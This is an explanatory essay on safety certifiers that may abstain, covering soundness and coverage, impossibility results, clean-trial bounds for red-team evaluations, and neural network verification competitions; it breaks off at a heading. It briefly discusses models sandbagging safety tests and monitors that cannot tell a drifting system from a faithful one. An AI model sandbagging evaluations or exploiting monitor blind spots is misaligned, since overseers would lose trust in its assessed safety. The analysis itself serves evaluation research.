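# Safety certifiers that may abstain: soundness and coverage from neural network verification to safety cases

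## Soundness, completeness and abstention

A safety certifier is a procedure that examines an AI system, or a single output of one, and either answers "safe" or abstains, giving no verdict. Engineers let certifiers abstain when a wrong "safe" would do much more damage than a missing one. Formal verification tools try to prove that a neural network's output stays within bounds for every input in some region. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of one input and certifies the answer if enough of the copies get the same label. Selective classifiers, and language models with a calibrated "I don't know", withhold answers they are likely to get wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for instance because the model could not cause a given harm even if its user tried. Nearly every one of these fields has its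 own name for abstention, such as "unknown", a timeout, "I don't know" or "cannot rule out".

Some certifiers can also answer "unsafe", usually by producing a concrete input on which the system fails. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a verifier three possible outputs: the property holds, the property is violated, or the result is unknown.

A certifier is sound if everything it certifies as safe really is safe. It is complete if it certifies everything that is safe. A verdict of "safe" on something unsafe is a false certificate, so a sound certifier issues none. (The literature has no settled name for this error. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls it a false positive, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls it a false negative, because there the violation counts as the positive finding. In bug detection,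 as Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, explain, soundness means catching every error of a certain class. That comes to the same thing once someone treats a clean report as a certificate.)

The 2019 survey defines completeness more strictly, requiring that a verifier never return "unknown". This definition assumes unlimited running time. Every real run has a time limit, so a verifier that is complete in theory still abstains in practice when it times out.

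A certifier that abstains on every case is sound, because it never issues a false certificate. One that answers "safe" to every case is complete. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* illustrates the trade-off with a bank that lets some fraudulent card payments through and also rejects an honest traveller's card. Declining every card would prevent the fraud but also block every honest payment. Soundness therefore tells a user very little without coverage, the share of cases on which the certifier does not abstain.

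Coverage takes some care to read. Suppose that 60 of 100 networks are safe, and that a sound certifier which can only answer "safe" or abstain certifies 30. Its coverage is 30%, and it has found half of the safe networks. On a batch with no safe networks in it, the same certifier ought to have a coverage of zero. Low coverage can therefore mean a weak certifier or a bad batch, and telling them apart requires knowing how many of the cases were safe, which is usually what nobody knows. (How much an abstention costs depends on the fallback, meaning whatever happens to the case next.)

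### Three grades of soundness

People use "sound" for guarantees of quite different strength. The strongest is proved soundness, where a theorem covers every input in a stated region. One common method computes bounds that enclose every output the network could produce on that region. If every value within the bounds is safe, the network's true outputs are too. The bounds are normally wider than necessary, so they can include unsafe values even when the network never produces any. The verifier then ends in what *FAME* calls a "don't know" state. The proof also concerns the network as a mathematical object, whereas the deployed program rounds numbers in its arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

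Statistical soundness is weaker. The certifier draws a random sample, and its certificate is false with probability at most δ, which the user picks in advance (0.05 or 0.001, for example). *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the phrase "probably sound" for such methods. If the evaluators repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, at most a fraction δ of the repeats would produce a false certificate, which is different from the probability that the certified system will fail.

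A safety case offers argued soundness, meaning that no theorem connects the evidence to the conclusion. Reviewers judge whether the tests were hard enough, whether the evaluators' elicitation (their effort to bring out a model's full ability) was adequate, and whether the model was sandbagging (performing below its ability on the test). If they are wrong about any of these, the certificate may be false, and no formula gives the probability of that. Real certificates often mix grades of soundness, and a mixed certificate is only as strong as its weakest step. For example, if a theorem covers test inputs that only resemble the real ones, applying it to the real ones still depends on an argument about the resemblance.

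### Why a sound certifier must sometimes abstain

The classic reason is Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. To see why, suppose there were a perfect checker for "never does the harmful thing". For any program Q, we could write a new program that first simulates Q and then does the harmful thing. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would settle, for every Q, whether Q finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

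Abstention avoids this problem because a certifier can be right about every program it answers for if it leaves some undecided. The theorem also does not rule out success on any particular program. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers the objection that real systems are finite and can be built to halt, so one could in principle be checked exhaustively. He replies that no algorithm extends this to all finite configurations at once, which matters for a system that keeps rewriting itself. He concedes that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may be infeasible. This concession is the more relevant point for a certifier that examines one finished model.

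Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, turns limits of this kind into a trilemma: no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that its running time grows only polynomially with the number of weights (the learned numbers that make up a network). Her verifier outputs "aligned" or "unaligned", so withholding a certificate from an aligned system counts as a failure of completeness. She gives two arguments. One is computational. Sound and complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, hence intractable on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, and for systems able to run arbitrary programs Rice's theorem makes it impossible outright. (Agarwal notes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, fall under the argument from cost and escape Rice's.)

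The other argument is statistical, and she illustrates it with a simple example in which a system is a single threshold θ between 0 and 1. For an input x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1, the good behaviour, if x > θ, and 0 otherwise. It is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, that is, if θ ≤ 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that queries no inputs in that range gets the same answers from both systems, so it must give them the same verdict. If the verifier is sound, that verdict cannot be "aligned", because the second system is not.

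Agarwal quantifies the loss by letting the verifier make n queries, which cut the interval into n + 1 pieces. At least one piece has width 1/(n + 1) or more, and she places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of it. The systems in the lower half of that piece are aligned, those in the upper half are not, and no query separates them. A sound verifier must withhold the certificate from all of them, so a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide goes uncertified. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, no aligned system is certified.

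There is something fishy about this. The gap depends on placing the boundary after the queries, whereas anyone who asks for a certificate normally fixes the standard first. If the verifier's designer knows that the boundary is 0.05, one query at x = 0.05 does nearly the whole job. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so the verifier certifies. An output of 0 means that θ is 0.05 or more, so it withholds. The only aligned system it misses is the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. Completeness does still fail, by that one system, but the 1/(2(n + 1)) has gone; the nine queries were simply in the wrong places. (The trick works because threshold systems have a known and very simple shape, so that one answer settles infinitely many others. Large neural networks have no such convenient shape, and for them the worry about inputs nobody tried is a serious one. The formula just doesn't measure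 it.)

The bigger problem is that the statistical argument assumes the verifier learns about the system only by querying it. In the threshold example, the system has one weight, θ. A verifier that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast.

In her own experiment, Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. She then applied interval bound propagation, which passes a whole box of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes bounds on the value of each unit. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and abstained from 64% upward. For the full region, it could guarantee only an output above 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that her statistical theorem predicts. But the method certified boxes containing infinitely many inputs without querying any of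 them individually, and it abstained on larger boxes because its bounds had grown too loose. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so its output may drop below 0.5 somewhere in the full region. If it does, the method was right to abstain there.

The trilemma still holds, because the computational argument is enough to establish it. No verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, so any sound and tractable verifier must abstain on some safe networks. This is a worst-case result, and how often such a verifier abstains on the networks people actually build is an empirical question.

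### Black-box and white-box certifiers

The objection to Agarwal depends on the distinction between black-box and white-box certifiers. A black-box certifier uses only a system's outputs on test inputs, while a white-box certifier also uses the system's internals, such as its weights. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) further divides black-box evaluators into passive ones, which draw test inputs at random, and adaptive ones, which choose each input based on earlier outputs.

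Black-box testing needs many queries to find rare failures. If a failure occurs on a fraction ε of the test inputs, a passive evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to find it with probability 1 − η. For a failure on one input in 10,000 and a 95% chance of finding it, that is roughly 30,000 queries. Under Srivastava's analysis, the number of samples a white-box evaluator needs depends on how reliably a probe of the model's internals detects the dangerous condition, not on how rare the failure is. This requires the strong assumption that the probe's reliability is known. The white-box evaluator is also allowed to sample from actual deployment, while the black-box evaluator is not, so some of its advantage does not come from access to the weights.

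Reading more of the system does not remove the underlying limit, either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of it: if two possible runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other, no monitor that reads only the record can certify both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same record does not help. For example, a real and an invented reference in a paper's bibliography can look identical, and only a search of the literature can distinguish them. A sound certifier in this position has to abstain until it gets information from outside the record.

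Two further impossibility results sound more sweeping than they are. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that every fixed sound proof system leaves some true cases of policy compliance uncertified. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x encode the input, output and applicable policy of one interaction with an AI system. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, the proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x exceeds n". If it could, a program shorter than n could search through all proofs until it found such a statement and then print x, which would contradict the statement. The result assumes only that the proof system is sound, that a computer can list its proofs, and that compliant cases are plentiful enough that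 some of them are complex.

The unprovable statement joins two claims, that a case is complex and that it complies with the policy, and the system cannot prove the claim about complexity. If the policy is a minimum stopping distance, a computer can work out the distance in each case and compare it with the minimum, however complex the scene, and a proof system of ordinary strength can certify every compliant case. The general conclusion therefore fails for any policy that a machine can check case by case. Hasan in effect concedes this by suggesting that a separate proof of compliance be attached to each output, since a fixed checker that accepts all those proofs is certifying the cases in question.

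Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, study AI systems that may abstain. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, which is the same as soundness. A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

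Suppose that the AI system, A, judges whether programs always halt. The proof uses a program, G, that takes as input another program and a purported log of A judging it. If the log is genuine and ends in "always halts", G runs the other program and returns something different from its result. Otherwise, G stops at once. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But if A approved G, someone could give G itself and the log of that approval as input. G would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is a contradiction. So A must withhold its approval from G, even though anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts.

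The same construction works for "never enters a harmful state", provided that A always halts and does not enter such states itself. Retraining A to handle G produces a new system, which has its own G. The argument takes A's accuracy as a premise and relies on one contrived program per system. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that A could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. A certifier that abstained only on G would be excellent.

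### What a run of clean trials proves

Many black-box certificates bound a system's failure rate using a run of trials without a failure. If the system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives 1 − δ^(1/n). After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below this value. The value is a confidence bound, a limit computed from a sample that holds except with probability δ. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At that confidence level, 3/n is a good approximation.

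*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, the bound puts its harm rate below 0.57%. But a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance to under 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model fails on one in 10,000.

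To turn the bound into a certifier, the user chooses a target risk α, the highest failure rate they will accept. The certifier returns "safe" if the bound is below α and abstains otherwise. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. The tolerance was fixed in advance at 20%, so the result counted as confirming safety under the protocol. With a target of 10%, the same result would have required the certifier to abstain.

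The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, and often they are not. Many prompts in a benchmark are often written from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of just 0.1 within families, the prompts carry only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. As a rough correction, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 150, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to nearly 2%. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. With no rejections among a set of coding agents' solutions, the upper limit on the share of solutions rejected is 4.95% if the solutions are independent. If only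 the 25 underlying tasks are independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Even if all 91 available tasks had been tested without a rejection, the limit would have been 3.24%, so a certifier with a target of 3% would have had to abstain whatever the results.

The trials must also come from the conditions of use, because a clean run bounds the failure rate only on inputs like those in the test. If the failures occur on inputs that are common in use but almost never sampled in the test, the run gives no bound on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the attack prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Someone therefore has to argue that the test resembles the use, so a bound that is statistically sound for the test has only argued soundness once the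 system is deployed. Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary use. The attack prompts may well be more similar to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

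## Neural network verification: α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

A neural network verifier takes a network's weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove, without sampling, that the condition holds everywhere in the region. A successful proof covers every input in the region, whereas a run of clean trials only bounds the failure rate on inputs like those tested. But someone must first define the region and the condition mathematically, which is easy for pixel values and very hard for most of what people mean by "safe".

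The property that researchers study most, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, is local robustness. Suppose that a classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score, and that the image x₀ belongs to class c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

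f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 2/255, each colour value of each pixel may change independently by up to two of its 255 steps.

A photograph of the same object taken from one step to the left lies far outside the region. Each certificate also covers only the region around one x₀, so certifying ten thousand test images proves nothing about the next photograph. A user can run the verifier on that photograph too, but without a correct label, the certificate shows only that small changes would not alter the network's answer, which may be wrong. Even when the label is known, a network that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust at every picture of a cat, for any ε. Some specifications go beyond pixel noise, but the changes they allow can still be small. One benchmark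 for robot vision allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

### An example by hand

Local robustness asks whether certain differences between scores stay positive, and a network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers answer such a question. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let

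y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

and ask whether y is always positive. It is. For x below 0 the second term vanishes and y = x + 1.5, which is at least 0.5. For x above 0 the two x's cancel and y = 1.5. So the true minimum is 0.5, at x = −1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) does too, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound does not rule out a negative y, so the verifier abstains. No x actually reaches the bound, because the first term is 0 only at x = −1 and the second is 1 only at x = 1.

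A better method keeps x in the formulas. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two endpoints. And since x + 1 is never negative, ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Hence

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5,

which proves the property, with a bound that happens to be exact.

Splitting the interval at 0 also works, even with plain interval arithmetic. On the left half, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0 and ReLU(x) is 0, so y ≥ 0.5. On the right half, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so again y ≥ 0.5.

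Suppose the question is instead whether y always stays below 2. The verifier needs a line below ReLU(x) this time, and any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 will do. This gives y ≤ 1.5 + (1 − λ)x, which is at most 2.5 − λ. With λ = 0 the bound is 2.5 and the verifier abstains, but with λ = 1 the bound is 1.5, the true maximum, which proves that y stays below 2. The verifier's choice of slope can therefore determine whether it abstains.

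### From two neurons to a network

Interval bound propagation, the method in Agarwal's experiment, repeats the interval calculation layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, with x between l and u. The lower bound on the layer's output is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to 0, and W⁻ does the same for the negative ones. Swapping l and u gives the upper bound. This takes little computation, but each layer can loosen the bounds, as in the small example. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic, which treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, gives −4 to 4.

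The errors compound with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced the careful bounds on some inner neurons with interval bounds, in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers. They were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to certify anything.

CROWN generalises the calculation with straight lines, working backwards from the output. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with a line below its graph, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with a line above it. (In the example, ReLU(x) had the coefficient −1, so a lower bound on y needed an upper bound on ReLU(x).) Substituting back through all the layers leaves a single linear function of the original input, whose minimum over a box is easy to calculate.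 This method loses precision only at unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative. The others, like ReLU(x + 1) above, are already straight lines over the region. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, which in the example would move λ from 0 to 1.

All these methods are sound but incomplete, and better slopes do not remove every failure. Let x lie between −1 and 1 again, and take

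z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)/2 + 0.4.

ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so z is 0.4 everywhere. But a verifier that bounds each neuron separately cannot use this relation. At x = 0 its bounds allow the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be as high as 1, which would make z = −0.1. No choice of lines gives a better lower bound, so the verifier abstains on a property that is trivially true. This is the basic limit of convex relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of each neuron with a filled-in shape around it. Even the tightest convex shape around each single neuron loses the relations between neurons, and a real network has thousands of neurons. Cutting planes, which are extra constraints that link several neurons, recover some of what is lost. Splitting at x = 0 recovers all of it here, because on each half both neurons are straight lines and z is exactly 0.4.

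### Why complete verifiers still abstain

Branch-and-bound does the splitting automatically. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier divides the region, or picks an unstable neuron and treats its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. It computes new bounds for each part and divides again wherever they are still too loose. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines this with the methods above. The β stands for extra variables that bring the constraints from earlier splits into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once.

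With enough splits, every ReLU is linear within each part, and the method is complete. But n unstable neurons can require up to 2^n parts, which is about 10^90 for 300 unstable neurons. A better algorithm might avoid most of this work on most networks, but probably not on all of them, because verification is NP-complete. As a result, even complete verifiers run into their time limits.

The proof of NP-completeness translates logical formulas into networks, and one competition benchmark does this literally. Each of its 100 networks encodes a formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables, and some input produces the forbidden output exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN solved all 100. (Formulas of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, so this isn't as alarming for complexity theory as it may sound.)

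### The competition's rules and scoring

Most measurements of how often verifiers abstain come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe the two latest rounds. Seven tools took part in 2025 and 13 in 2026. α,β-CROWN has won every round since 2021.

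An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Anyone may propose a benchmark. The proposer sets the time limits, which normally total at most six hours. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track. The organisers run the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost.

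A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof that the property holds or for a valid counterexample. It scores nothing for "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. An answer that is right with probability p therefore scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. If p is 90%, answering loses 6 points on average, so the tool does better to abstain.

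The 93.75% confidence threshold for claiming a proof applies only if false claims are always exposed. The organisers usually do not know the true answer, and they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If a claim is correct with probability p, and a false claim is exposed with probability q, claiming a proof earns 10 − 160q(1 − p) points on average. The threshold falls to 87.5% when q = 0.5, and when q is below 1/16, claiming a proof gains points on average at any confidence. On a 2026 benchmark of small vision transformers, from which its proposers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's claims, so ACT got full marks.

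The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, and they publish negative totals as 0, which creates another loophole. Agate, which had a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, ended one benchmark on −97,530 points and scored 0, the same as if it had abstained throughout. A tool that expects no points on a benchmark therefore cannot lower its score by guessing, so the 93.75% threshold applies only to tools that have points to lose.

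### What the verifiers solved

In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95%), proving that the property holds in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in 1,082. All but one of the 124 unsolved instances were in image classification: 71 in a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes; 27 in CORA; and 25 in TinyImageNet. The other was in MetaRoom, the robot vision benchmark.

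The 2026 track was larger, with 24 benchmarks instead of 16. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of its 3,373 instances, or 94%, and left 209. (One of the 209 counted as an incorrect result, on a benchmark built to catch unsound verifiers.)

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
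| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO (object detection) | not given | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| cGAN, MetaRoom, ml4acopf and SoundnessBench | 4,000–68 million | 250 | 177 | 69 | 4 (one each) |
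| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten other benchmarks | 100–67 million | 882 | 723 | 159 | 0 |

These figures also give a lower bound of 90% on α,β-CROWN's completeness in the competition, meaning the share of safe instances it certified. It found counterexamples to 1,182 instances, so at most 2,191 were safe, and it proved 1,982 of those. But almost a third of all the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved, by either proof or counterexample, drops from 94% to 91%.

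ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. The properties to be verified cover ranges of flight situations rather than small changes to one recorded case. When researchers first checked the ten properties, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds.

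Splitting seems to account for much of this. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting at all. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but made only 544 proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The comparison isn't quite fair, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks exclude whatever CROWN can prove. Still, it is a reasonable picture of what a non-specialist gets with little effort. (A different kind of low effort did much better. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write a verifier over two months, and this tool, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 instances solved and no incorrect results in the regular track.)

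A network's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 instances unsolved on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Results also depend on the type of network, the size of the input region and the time limit. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance for VGG-16, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

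The proposers picked many of the instances for their difficulty, so none of these percentages is an abstention rate for ordinary use. For CIFAR-100, they excluded every image that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they excluded the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. A verifier that abstains on 20% of the remaining CIFAR-100 instances would abstain less often on a random sample of test images, but the competition results are not enough to tell how much less.

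The size of this effect is known for one benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. He then built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from the same six networks by sampling cases according to how long they had taken, so 18 of its 60 instances had already timed out. In the competition, where time limits averaged six minutes, essentially the same verifier left 22 of the 60 unsolved, or 37%, which is about seven times the abstention rate in Kaulen's original run.

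Even the 5% is an average over very different networks, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3%. The 2,994 runs that timed out without a verdict would alone take about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

### Networks trained to be verified

Kaulen's six networks are also unusual in that he trained them to be easy to verify. Certified training uses the verifier's bounds during training. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds on the scores over the whole ε-region. It then takes the worst case, with the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and adjusts the weights so that the correct class still scores highest. This favors weights that keep the intervals narrow. Kaulen's method, MTL-IBP, mixes this worst-case loss with the loss on altered images found by an attack, because training on intervals alone severely restricts the network.

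The price is accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 right (it is a set of small photographs in ten classes). The networks in Kaulen's benchmark did much worse:

| Radius ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
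| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Every timeout counts as a failure, which is the cautious convention. The true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the figure in the last column.

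Of the two networks at 2/255, the narrower one has the higher certified accuracy, by almost six percentage points. But the verifier timed out more than twice as often on the wide network. If most of those images are in fact robust, the wide network is the more robust of the two, as well as the more accurate, but these results don't show whether they are. A developer who picks networks by certified accuracy is partly picking those that are easier to verify. That may be the right choice if they need the certificate, but it won't necessarily give them the most robust network.

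Neural networks can approximate essentially any continuous function, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this theorem has a counterpart for verification. Close to a given network there is another for which even interval bounds are precise enough. The accuracy lost in certified training is therefore avoidable in principle, but the known construction is likely to be exponential in size, and no one has a practical way to avoid the loss. At the larger radius of 8/255, a change of about 3% in each colour value, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35%.

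### The distance to language models

The largest network in the 2026 regular track was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Developers have since released language models with a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. VGG-16's size also overstates the state of the art, because it is an image classifier built from ReLUs and similarly simple parts. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the ViT benchmark had at most 76,000 parameters. Even for these, the benchmark's proposers had cut the layers to two or three and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to bound.

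Transformers are harder partly because their attention layers multiply changing quantities together, and straight lines fit products less well than they fit a ReLU. Bounds for these operations are improving. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, interpolate between earlier linear bounds and verify many instances that existing methods cannot, with a growing advantage in deeper networks. Memory is a more mundane obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to run CROWN on a network whose weights took up four, and they could roughly halve this by dividing the work between two processors. During branch-and-bound, they found, the adjustable slopes for each neuron use more memory than the weights do. (Some tools fall back on sampling for larger networks, which gives only a probabilistic certificate.)

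Researchers who want formal guarantees for language models therefore verify small parts of them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff study replacement networks, which imitate one layer of a language model using features that people can label. An auditor might read these labels to see whether a request concerns, say, growing a pathogen. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound how much a replacement's output can differ from the real layer's when synonyms replace words in the input. They build the region for each layer from the activations that such inputs produce there, instead of propagating a region from the model's input, because verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. The resulting certificate covers one layer, and the region is not proven to contain every activation the earlier layers could produce. The certified results were also weak. In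 one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20, even after training designed to help the verifier.

I would be less worried about size if there were a good property to verify.

"Small change" has a plain meaning for pixels but not for sentences, where one word can reverse the meaning. The usual workaround, used in the safeNLP benchmark, is to build the region from paraphrases. The benchmark's sentences, which are medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, are paraphrased, and a language model turns each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point. The region for each sentence is the smallest box containing the points for its paraphrases, and the property to verify is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

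α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these instances, so its coverage was perfect, but the certificate says nothing about the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where nothing is proved. The 662 counterexamples are hard to interpret too, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

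## False certificates from sound verifiers: SoundnessBench

In the 2023 round of the verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for all 200 properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, proved 79. Neither tool found a counterexample, so Marabou got full marks. Its result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that Marabou uses for part of the work. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) mentions the problem in a note but lists no incorrect results for Marabou. Without the 100 points from this benchmark, Marabou would have come fourth overall instead of second.

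Marabou's method is sound in theory, and the false certificates came from its implementation. Comparing tools could not expose them, because only a counterexample refutes a claimed proof, and α,β-CROWN had abstained on the other 121 properties. Those abstentions were consistent with Marabou being either the better verifier or broken. The proposers had also screened the instances with an attack, so any counterexample left in the benchmark was one that an attack had missed.

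ACT claimed 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026. These may be correct, but ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere that year, and the scoring does not distinguish its perfect result from Marabou's.

### Planting counterexamples

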